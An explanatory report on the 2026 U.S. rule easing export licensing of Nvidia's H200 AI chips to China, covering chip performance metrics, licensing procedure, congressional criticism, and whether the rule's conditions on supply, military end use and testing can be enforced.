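# Criticism in Washington of the January 2026 approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to China

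## The H200 chip, export licenses and the decision to allow sales

In January 2026 the United States Department of Commerce created a legal way for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to customers in China. Since 2022, American policy had been to keep chips of that class out of China. Lawmakers of both parties and some former security officials objected, arguing mainly that the sales would shrink America's lead in AI and strengthen China's armed forces. Government officials replied that controlled sales would strengthen American industry. Much of the argument depends on how powerful the H200 is and what the government permitted.

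### The chip

An AI chip performs far more simple calculations at once than an ordinary computer processor. Developers need these chips both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over weeks of computation on large amounts of data, and to run the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Few companies can make the chips, and ABC News, in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), attributes the chip shortage partly to a shortage of the fast memory they contain.

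How useful a chip is for AI work depends largely on how many calculations it completes per second and on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move on and off it per second, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Training needs plenty of both, while inference often depends more on bandwidth. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who firmly opposes the sales, adds that buyers connect chips in very large numbers, so a country's total computing power, or compute, depends on both the number and the quality of its chips.

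Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-center chips, released in 2022 and 2024, belong to its Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell and then, in 2026, by Rubin. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, with six stacks of a newer type compared with the H100's five. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, but Nvidia reduced its processing power so that it could be sold in China under the rules of the time.

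By the time of the decision, the H200 belonged to the previous generation, but it was hardly obsolete. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a 2025 study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on chips from the same Hopper generation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favored the sales, acknowledged in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that China would be getting good American chips, "but not America's best."

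| Chip | Generation | Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, reduced for China | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | Hopper | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 3.4 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 8.0 |

The speeds are the ones the Institute for Progress uses, and the H200's bandwidth comes from Nvidia's datasheet (2024). Rubin extends the lead again. The research group Epoch AI cites Nvidia's own figure that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

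The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20 but moves data only about a fifth faster. A Chinese company that switched to the H200 would therefore gain a great deal when training models, but much less for some kinds of work that involve only running them.

### How the government scores a chip

The fourth column of the table holds the score that American export rules use, total processing performance or TPP. The formula is short:

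TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number it works on. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so ranking them by speed alone would favor those doing the least precise arithmetic. Multiplying speed by bit length corrects for this. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The bank MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives the same result, rounded to 15.8 thousand, and 2.4 thousand for the H20.

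Nvidia's datasheet lists about twice this speed, 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations per second. That figure includes the gain from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Export officials count the speed without it.

TPP is better for comparing chips within a generation than across generations. Blackwell chips such as the B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot. According to server specifications listed by the Institute for Progress, a B300 performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. Its TPP at 8 bits is 36,000. The H200 therefore has 29 percent of the B300's processing power if developers can use 4-bit arithmetic, and 44 percent if they cannot. In December 2025 the institute's industry contacts knew of no company that was fully using 4-bit arithmetic for training,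 so the 44 percent figure was more realistic at the time, though the institute expected 4-bit use to spread.

### How an export license works

American law requires a license to sell advanced chips to China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the authority for this requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on applications.

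The exporter submits a license application naming the product, the buyer and the intended use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, officials then examine the item and its use, the reliability of each party to the deal and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. The bureau's *Procedures for processing license applications* require officials to resolve each application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days.

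Export rules set how inclined officials should be to approve a license application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, without that presumption. Neither policy determines the outcome. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS made clear in 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual cases under a presumption of denial. Officials conducting case-by-case review can still refuse every application.

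Removing the presumption of denial changes who has to make the argument about a license, and also how companies behave. In the January rule, BIS predicted about 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply without that presumption.

### The controls from 2018 to 2025

The restrictions that the H200 decision loosened began in President Trump's first term as controls on particular companies. In April 2018 the government imposed a near-total ban on sales of American components to the telecommunications company ZTE, as Zongyuan Zoe Liu recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. It also put Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, on a list of firms that need a license to buy American technology. In 2020 it extended the Huawei controls to chips that foreign factories make with American tools.

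The Biden administration shifted from restricting companies to restricting the technology itself. In October 2022, BIS barred exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. McGuire describes the aim of policy from 2022 on as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in AI.

Nvidia responded with chips built to fit the rules. The 2022 test depended partly on how fast chips pass data to one another, so Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 with slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by introducing total processing performance (TPP) as the measure. Nvidia then designed the H20. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

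Before the H200 decision, Nvidia had already lawfully sold China a chip with the same raw processing power. It could sell the H800 there until late 2023, and the company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. According to the Institute for Progress, the H800 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as the H100 and H200, though the H200 has faster memory and does not have the H800's slowed links. In a letter of December 3, 2025, in the weeks before the H200 decision, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim called the H20 the most powerful AI chip that the United States had ever sold to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), but the H800 had a higher processing speed.

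Trump's second administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a license. Three months later, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, it told Nvidia that shipments could resume. It issued licenses in August on terms that gave the U.S. government a share of the proceeds. In September, according to ITIF, the Chinese government told Chinese companies to stop buying. That autumn Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Blackwell that Nvidia had designed for China. By late November, the press was reporting that officials were considering allowing sales of the H200 instead.

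### The announcement and the rule

Trump announced the decision on social media on December 8, 2025, after weeks of deliberation with advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). In the post, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, he wrote that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security." The government would take 25 percent. Trump had informed the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and said Xi responded positively. The approval did not cover Blackwell and Rubin chips, Fortune (2025) noted. In the same post, Trump accused the Biden administration of making American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, an apparent reference to chips like the H20.

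The social media post had no effect on the regulation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended on January 13, 2026, with a final rule that took effect two days later. In the press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, argued that export controls should evolve with technology. BIS did not invite public comment beforehand, and the 2018 act does not require it to.

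The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but did not itself license any sale. The class covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A chip must be under both limits. (McGuire's summary of the rule joins them with "or," which would make many more chips eligible.) The exporter must also certify that the sale meets conditions on supply, customers and testing. Without those certifications, the presumption of denial applies.

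The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that would reach China through a third country and for sales to Chinese-owned data centers abroad.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, describes the rule as a statement of current policy, which the administration can change whenever it likes.

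### Thirteen times what?

McGuire wrote in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the regulation allowed the export of chips "13 times more powerful than what was previously permitted." The multiple appears to be based on a number in the old regulation, 1,600, rather than on the best chip China could buy before, since 21,000 divided by 13 is roughly 1,600.

Under the October 2023 rule, BIS controlled every data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as the law firm Wiley explained at the time in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Chips below that level faced a second test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. A chip with a high enough density was controlled at a TPP as low as 1,600. This test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one forbidden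 chip. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, but it passed because Nvidia used a very large piece of silicon, which kept the density low.

Several ratios are therefore available, and they answer different questions.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New legal ceiling to the lowest old threshold | 21,000 ÷ 1,600 | 13.1 |
| New legal ceiling to the old threshold for all data-center chips | 21,000 ÷ 4,800 | 4.4 |
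| H200 to the lowest old threshold | 15,832 ÷ 1,600 | 9.9 |
| H200 to H20 | 15,832 ÷ 2,368 | 6.7 |

McGuire's figure of 13 is the first of these. It compares the new legal threshold with the lowest of the old ones. In an earlier article, McGuire gives two more figures, nine times the old maximum and "over six times" the H20, which match the last two rows after rounding. The Institute for Progress gives "almost 10x" for the third row. For the fourth it gives "almost 6x," which is slightly lower than the ratio calculated from its own speed figures.

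The figure of 6.7 is the most useful for judging what a Chinese buyer stood to gain, since it compares a chip that Nvidia could now apply to sell with the one it had been allowed to sell a few months earlier. The figure of 13 measures how far BIS raised the legal limit. The H200 reaches only about three quarters of the permitted score because the limit also has to cover the more powerful MI325X.

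## Who objected in January 2026 and what they asked for

On January 14, 2026, the day after BIS announced the January rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party." All three witnesses opposed selling the H200 to China, and members of both parties warned against letting China have advanced American chips. Some wanted the decision reversed, some wanted the new rule strictly enforced, and the committee's chairman wanted Congress to have a say in each sale.

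### The witnesses

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing notice, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), lists Matt Pottinger, Oren Cass and Jon Finer as witnesses. Nobody from Nvidia or the Commerce Department testified, so the hearing is a good source for the case against the sales but doesn't reliably show how experts in general were divided.

Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. His written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), compared the sales to handing China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He then disputed three beliefs that he called myths and blamed for misleading policymakers.

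One claim that Pottinger called a myth was that China's chip industry is only "nanoseconds" behind America's, a phrase from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Pottinger answered mainly by quoting Chinese developers. At a conference at Tsinghua University four days before the hearing, Lin Junyang, an AI scientist at Alibaba, had put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, because China is short of compute. Another supposed myth was that China would become "addicted" to American chips and stop trying to make its own. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had just told Chinese state media that imports would not weaken the country's resolve to develop its own technology. The last was that America had already lost the race, which Pottinger dismissed as defeatism.

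His three recommendations went well beyond the H200:

1. Let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to reproduce technology that America already has. Pottinger likened this to the 1980s, when American research on missile defense alarmed the Soviet Union.
2. Press the administration to reverse the decision, and have Congress write lasting limits into policy so that no administration can repeat it. Congress should also close the loopholes through which Chinese companies make, buy or rent computing power.
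3. Persuade allies to match American controls. Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell China some chipmaking machines, and service equipment in Chinese factories, in ways that American firms could not.

Pottinger called the conditions in the Commerce Department's rule "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough." He also suggested that Trump might not realize how much damage the decision would do, and urged lawmakers to take their objections directly to the president.

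Finer held the same post under President Biden and testified in a personal capacity. He and Pottinger had known the same newsroom corridor in Hong Kong some 25 years earlier, when both were journalists. In the *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026), Finer asked the committee for four things:

1. Prevent the erosion of existing controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and strengthen them over time.
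2. Reject Chinese efforts to win concessions on national security, including export controls and Taiwan, in trade negotiations.
3. Stay aligned with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies supply much of the industry.
4. Reduce American dependence on Chinese supplies, such as critical minerals.

The statement does not mention Nvidia or the H200 and criticizes the decision only by implication. Finer criticized it more directly in person. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns in House* reports that he doubted the government could enforce limits on the sales and feared a precedent for selling "even more advanced chips." A Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, adds that he expected the rule to create a lot of new work for the Commerce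 Department and to depend on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their customers.

Cass, the founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, opened by telling the committee that advanced computing power is essential to the economy and to new military capabilities, so denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security. He then said he had copied that statement word for word from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump White House had published the previous July. He said the administration had since "inexplicably reversed course."

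The quotation is accurate, but Cass left out part of the history. He reminded the committee that the administration had blocked the H20 in 2025, but not that it reversed that decision in July, the same month it published the plan. Officials evidently never took the quoted sentence to rule out every sale of AI chips to China. In December they became willing to license a more powerful chip.

Cass blamed business executives for the change and argued that Congress, which is ultimately responsible for export policy, had to intervene. He endorsed the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress time to review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries.

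### What the lawmakers wanted

Democrats on the committee condemned the decision. Gregory Meeks of New York, their senior member, called it a strategic mistake and doubted that the administration would "pick the right customers from the start," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. He also accused Trump of using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island compared the sales to giving opponents "our coordinates in the middle of a battle." Brad Sherman of California asked whether the government would sell China F-35 fighter jets for a cut of the price.

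Jim Costa, also of California, criticized one of the rule's conditions, the ban on military use. He said it "rings hollow" because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces. Pottinger agreed that the ban would be very hard, if not impossible, to enforce.

Republicans shared the worry but were slower to blame the policy. Michael McCaul of Texas said that "you cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China." BusinessWorld points out that he did not mention the H200, so although his statement sounds like a rejection of the rule, an official who considered the chip safe for civilian customers could have agreed with him.

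The chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, sounded as alarmed as any of the Democrats in his opening remarks, which the committee published as *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms Race* (2026). He warned that Nvidia's chips were so good that China would probably overtake America in AI if the company could sell them there freely. He named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as companies working for the Chinese military. But when Democrats attacked the rule, Mast defended it several times. He pointed out that it barred sales to military users and restricted remote access, and he called its know-your-customer (KYC) provisions, which require buyers to screen their own customers, "significant."

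These positions are compatible if "freely" is taken literally, because Mast was warning about unrestricted sales and the rule restricted them. He asked for a role for Congress. His committee already reviews sales of fighter jets and their engines and missiles, and he wanted similar oversight of chips with military uses. The AI OVERWATCH Act is his bill.

Bill Huizenga of Michigan said he appreciated the rule but made his support conditional on how the government applied it. He told the hearing that rules "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them." On February 24 he chaired a subcommittee hearing on export control enforcement. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), he began with a news report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. He added that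 Trump had "wisely" kept that chip from China.

The criticism was only partly bipartisan. Both parties feared what China might do with advanced chips, but those who openly called that day for the decision to be undone were Democrats and the witnesses, two of whom were conservatives.

### The administration's defense

Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, defended the policy the same day before a subcommittee of the House Science Committee. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* describes this as the administration's first public testimony on the new measures. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), published by Tech Policy Press, shows that members spent most of the hearing on other subjects, including state AI laws, education and the chatbot Grok, and that only two discussed the H200 with Kratsios.

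The first was Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, who welcomed the sales. He said he was glad that the government had "taken off the restrictions," because supplying China would keep American chips the industry standard. He compared them to VHS, the videotape format that drove its rival Betamax from the market. Earlier in the same Congress, he had joined a letter warning that Biden-era limits on chip exports would push allies toward foreign suppliers.

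Kratsios was more careful, calling the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and stressing that Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. Total exports could not exceed half the number of H200s sold to American customers, and none could go ahead unless American companies had enough chips. Chinese companies could not use the H200 in data centers abroad, where they might compete with American cloud providers. His account, in which the government had loosened the restrictions without removing them, is closer to the text of the rule than McCormick's.

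McCormick, who opposed the GAIN AI Act, also asked about the bill, which would guarantee American customers priority over Chinese ones. Kratsios took no position on the bill but said that BIS already had the powers it needed. Cass and Mast disagreed and were asking Congress for new legislation.

The second exchange was less friendly. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, asked whether the H200 could help design nuclear weapons, biological weapons or nerve agents, and how the administration planned to prevent it. Kratsios replied that China already had chips capable of such work. Foster answered that some of those were stolen and that "more is better." Kratsios said officials could see who the end users were when they considered a license. Foster then asked how they would know if a customer claiming to develop drugs was making nerve agents. Kratsios returned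 to his earlier answer, and Foster's time ran out. They were partly arguing about different things, Kratsios about whether China could do the work at all and Foster about how much of it China could do.

Other supporters made a more commercial case. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the agency's press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Nvidia told reporters that selling to vetted commercial customers "strikes a thoughtful balance" and would support American jobs.

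### The letters to the Commerce Department

Lawmakers had been pressing the department in writing since shortly after Trump's announcement. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 12 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He cited news reports that officials had approved the sales partly because a Huawei system performed as well as one built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and objected that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do it. He expressed "serious concerns" and asked for a briefing by January 15 on the evidence behind the decision. He did not ask Lutnick to reverse it, and he praised Trump throughout the letter.

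On December 22, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren made a more forceful demand. Members of the minority party usually cannot force an agency to hand over documents, but the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to provide licensing information when the chairman or senior minority member of an appropriate committee requests it. Meeks and Warren were both senior minority members of such committees, and Meeks' office said in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025) that they were using this power to demand information from Kessler by January 12. They wanted the license applications and notice of any approval within 48 hours, as Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *Lawmakers want US to disclose any approvals of Nvidia H200 China licences*. They also wanted a briefing on the chips' military potential and allies'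 reactions before BIS approved anything.

BIS announced the rule the day after that deadline. On the deadline itself, Meeks had joined Amo in another letter, this time to Lutnick. Amo's office, in *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips to China* (2026), presented it as a challenge to the whole decision. The letter, from the Office of Rep. Gabe Amo (2026), put five questions to Lutnick, with answers due by January 27:

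1. What analysis showed that the sales would benefit the United States?
2. Did the department consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies?
3. Did Lutnick agree with the Justice Department, which had called such chips "integral to modern military applications"?
4. How would the department keep them from the Chinese military?
5. How would the government use its 25 percent share of the revenue, and how could it collect that money when the law prohibits fees for export licenses?

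The Justice Department's phrase was awkward for the administration because prosecutors had used it a few hours before Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. It appeared in their December 8 announcement that they had broken up a network that smuggled H100 and H200 chips to China.

Moolenaar's next letter, on January 14, made a different argument from his first. He praised the new rule's requirement that exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, but explained why Nvidia might be unable to meet it. The H200 uses the same type of scarce high-bandwidth memory as some Blackwell chips. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Moolenaar argued that building the remaining chips, at least 1.3 million, would take memory away from American customers' orders. The letter, published by the House Select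 Committee on the CCP (2026), requested a briefing by January 25.

His calculation assumed those orders would go ahead, which was already in doubt. Reuters reported the same day that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country.

On January 28 Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again, calling for rigorous enforcement of the rule "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports" to China (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He described records showing that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently when DeepSeek appeared to be an ordinary civilian laboratory. Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had reportedly since begun using those models. Moolenaar argued that if Nvidia could not tell which customers would end up serving the military, it could not honestly certify that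 they would not. He asked for clearer guidance on the rule's ban on military use and for a briefing by February 13.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a reply to Meeks and Warren, and it is unclear whether it answered the other letters or gave Moolenaar any of the three briefings. Warren had called in December for Congress to compel Huang to testify, and she later invited him to a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI on June 11, 2026. Huang declined, according to a statement she released through the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

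### Four kinds of criticism

Critics of the H200 decision asked for at least four different things, though news reports tended to group them together. Their requests would have different effects on, for example, an application from Nvidia to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company.

| Demand | What would happen to the application | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of all such chips | BIS would have to refuse it, whatever the customer promised | Meeks, in a bill |
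| Reverse this decision | BIS would again start from a presumption of denial, but could make an exception | Pottinger, who also wanted lasting limits; Amo |
| Keep the rule but enforce it | BIS could approve it if Nvidia and the buyer really met the conditions | Huizenga; Moolenaar in January |
| Let Congress decide | BIS could approve it, but Congress would have time to block the sale | Mast; Cass |

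The first and last rows involve competing bills. Particle.news' *Democrats Challenge Trump's Approval of Nvidia H200 Sales to China* reports that Meeks proposed banning licenses to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Mast's bill would leave approvals with the executive branch, and a sale would go through unless majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to block it within 30 days.

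Several people belong in more than one row. Cass wanted to deny China advanced chips altogether, but the bill he endorsed would only give Congress the chance to do so. Pottinger asked for the approval to be reversed and for limits that would outlast the current administration, because a new rule could undo a reversal as easily as the January rule undid the old policy.

Moolenaar's place in the table is the most debatable. Formally, he accepted the rule and asked only that the department enforce it. But he also wrote that sales to supposedly civilian customers in China would "inevitably" end in violations of the ban on military use. If he was right, the department would have to refuse nearly every application to enforce the ban as he wished, and Nvidia would be little better off than under the prohibition Meeks proposed. Huizenga made the same demand but left room for a well-run licensing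 system to allow some sales.

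## The conditions in the Commerce Department rule and whether they can be enforced

Huizenga allowed that strict enforcement of the January rule might leave room for some sales, while Moolenaar was prepared to accept that it might stop them altogether. Which of these happens depends on what an exporter has to certify and how officials could check whether it is true.

Nvidia can certify some of the conditions from its own records, such as how fast the H200 is and how many it has sold. Others concern chip factories' orders or the future behavior of customers in China, which Nvidia cannot see. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, but did not say how. An exporter can get case-by-case review by promising to certify before it ships the chips.

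| Condition | What the exporter provides | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Chip specifications and a test certificate | An American laboratory |
| 50 percent cap | Number of chips shipped for use in the United States | BIS, using sales and customs records |
| No harm to American supply | A certification with supporting data | Customers with late orders; chip factories |
| No military use or user | A confirmation covering everyone in the deal | BIS and the other departments that review licenses |
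| Control of remote access | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of remote users | Mainly the buyer |
| Physical security | A description of the buyer's measures | Mainly the buyer |

### Performance and testing

A chip must be under both of the rule's limits, one on total processing performance (TPP) and one on memory bandwidth. The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

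The rule's summary also restricts the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The list of certifications does not repeat this restriction, but the 50 percent cap has a similar effect. If Nvidia designed a chip only for China, it would sell none in the United States and so could export none.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its links to other chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It may test a sample if it chooses the sample itself. An exporter could cheat only by mixing better chips into a shipment and hoping the laboratory missed them, and Nvidia has little reason to take that risk.

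The testing requirement is probably the easiest condition to enforce, but it does little to address the critics' main worry about who will use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its January announcement, collected in *News and Updates* (2026), that testing would verify a product's "performance and security," but the rule does not include a security test among the laboratory's duties.

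The testing forces the chips to pass through the United States, where the government can collect its 25 percent share as an import tariff. It also gives customs and Commerce Department inspectors a record of each shipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*.

### How many chips the cap allows

The introduction to the rule compares numbers of chips to set the 50 percent cap, while the binding text compares their total TPP. The result is the same for a single model such as the H200, because every unit has the same TPP. The cap applies to a running total, not a yearly one, counted from when the chip first went on sale to American customers to the date of the license application. Only chips shipped to customers in the United States for use there count toward the American total.

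BIS did not publish that total, so outside analysts had to estimate it. CNAS used this calculation:

Cap = 50% × H200s sold worldwide × share sold for use in the United States

50% × 2,000,000 × 85% = 850,000

The two million figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. CNAS judged that about two million of them were H200s, which first reached customers in the second quarter of 2024. The 85 percent figure is also derived indirectly, from Epoch AI's estimate that in early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power and countries other than China had another 11.5 percent. The American share outside China was therefore 74.4 ÷ 85.9, or about 87 percent, which CNAS rounded down. Each percentage point in this share changes the cap by 10,000 chips.

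AMD's MI325X has its own cap. CNAS put sales of that chip at the equivalent of 97,000 H200s, and the same calculation adds about 41,000 H200-equivalents, for a total of roughly 890,000.

McGuire reached a cap of one million H200s by treating the two million as sales to the United States alone. That assumption accounts for the entire difference of 150,000 from CNAS's figure. CNAS's figure is better supported because its two million is part of an estimate of Nvidia's total sales.

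The combined cap would roughly double if the government also licensed the H100. That chip is under both performance limits, has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H200, and would get a separate cap based on its own American sales.

| Chips the government licenses | Cap using CNAS's assumptions | Cap using McGuire's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 850,000 | 1 million |
| H200 and MI325X | about 890,000 H200-equivalents | not estimated |
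| H200 and H100 | about 1.8 million | 2 million |
| All newly eligible chips | 2.3 million H200-equivalents | not estimated |

The 1.8 million figure is based on the assumption that every non-H200 Hopper chip in Epoch AI's total was an H100. CNAS gives only the larger figure of 2.3 million, which includes other AMD chips. It considered the lower totals more likely because the new tariff covered only the H200 and the MI325X, which suggested that officials planned to license only those two.

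The cap can also grow. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), projected that the cap would rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. That rise would require American customers to buy another 300,000 older chips every quarter. IAPS based its estimate on Hopper production in 2024, but CNAS found that Hopper sales peaked around the end of that year and then fell sharply as buyers moved to Blackwell. CNAS's assumption that the cap would barely grow looks safer.

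Officials can check the cap fairly well. Customs records show how many chips are shipped to China, and BIS can ask Nvidia for the records behind its total American sales. The cap is weaker in another respect, because the administration can raise it or approve exports above it.

Officials had approved sales of 579,868 H200s by December 2, 2026, according to *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026), a post on Investment Watch Blog. If that number is right, approvals had reached 68 percent of CNAS's figure for the cap and 58 percent of McGuire's, so the cap had not yet forced officials to refuse anyone.

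### Whether the sales take chips from Americans

The supply condition is much harder to satisfy if officials read it literally. Nvidia must certify that the exports will not cause "any delay" in filling American orders, including new orders and orders for its other advanced chips. It must also certify that the exports will not divert foundry capacity (space in factories that make chips designed by other companies) from similar or better chips for American users.

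That promise is hard to keep during a shortage. According to CNAS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 with the same four-nanometer process and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips. Before the rule, TSMC's chief executive had said its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which had about 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had already sold all its 2026 output. Micron had also committed its production and could meet only half to two thirds of the demand from its main customers.

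Moolenaar's letter of January 14 concentrated on memory, but the rule's ban on diverting foundry capacity may not cover SK Hynix and Micron, which make their own memory and do not normally count as foundries. A shortage of their memory would clearly matter under the other half of the condition if it delayed an American order.

Moolenaar also overstated how many new chips Nvidia would have to make under the rule. His figure of at least 1.3 million assumed that Nvidia would fill every reported Chinese order, which the cap would not allow. Nvidia already had about 700,000 H200s in stock, so it would need to build at most 150,000 more under CNAS's limit of 850,000, or 300,000 more under McGuire's limit of one million. Selling chips that already exist uses no new memory or factory space, and would harm American customers only if they wanted those same chips.

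The shortage was real and lasting. In July 2026, Moolenaar and a Democratic colleague, George Whitesides, still described it as global in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). Any large new production run of H200s would therefore have been hard to reconcile with the condition.

IAPS argued that BIS had no way to check. An American company with a late order could complain, but it would have to show that exports to China had caused the delay. A foundry knows how it divides its capacity and has no reason to tell BIS. McGuire added that the department would struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false certification.

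These objections apply more strongly to punishing an exporter than to refusing a license. The rule requires "necessary supporting data," and officials can turn down an application if the data does not convince them, without having to prove that Nvidia is lying. For this reason, CNAS recommended putting a heavy burden of proof on exporters. Kratsios's assurance that no exports would go ahead unless American companies had enough chips depends on officials using their power to refuse licenses.

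The condition also does not cover orders from allied countries. An exporter could comply and still delay orders from Japan or Britain to serve China, even though the administration was trying to persuade such countries to buy American AI systems.

### Who the customer really is

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also confirm that no party to the deal is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organizations, and that no listed organization will use the chips remotely.

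Mast correctly told Democrats that the rule barred sales to military users. Pottinger's doubts about enforcing the ban matter most for customers that look civilian when they apply.

A front company can buy goods for an organization that could not buy them openly. CNAS gives the example of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC for its Ascend 910B processor. BIS would have to detect the same kind of deception, although the Sophgo case did not involve licensed exports of finished AI chips.

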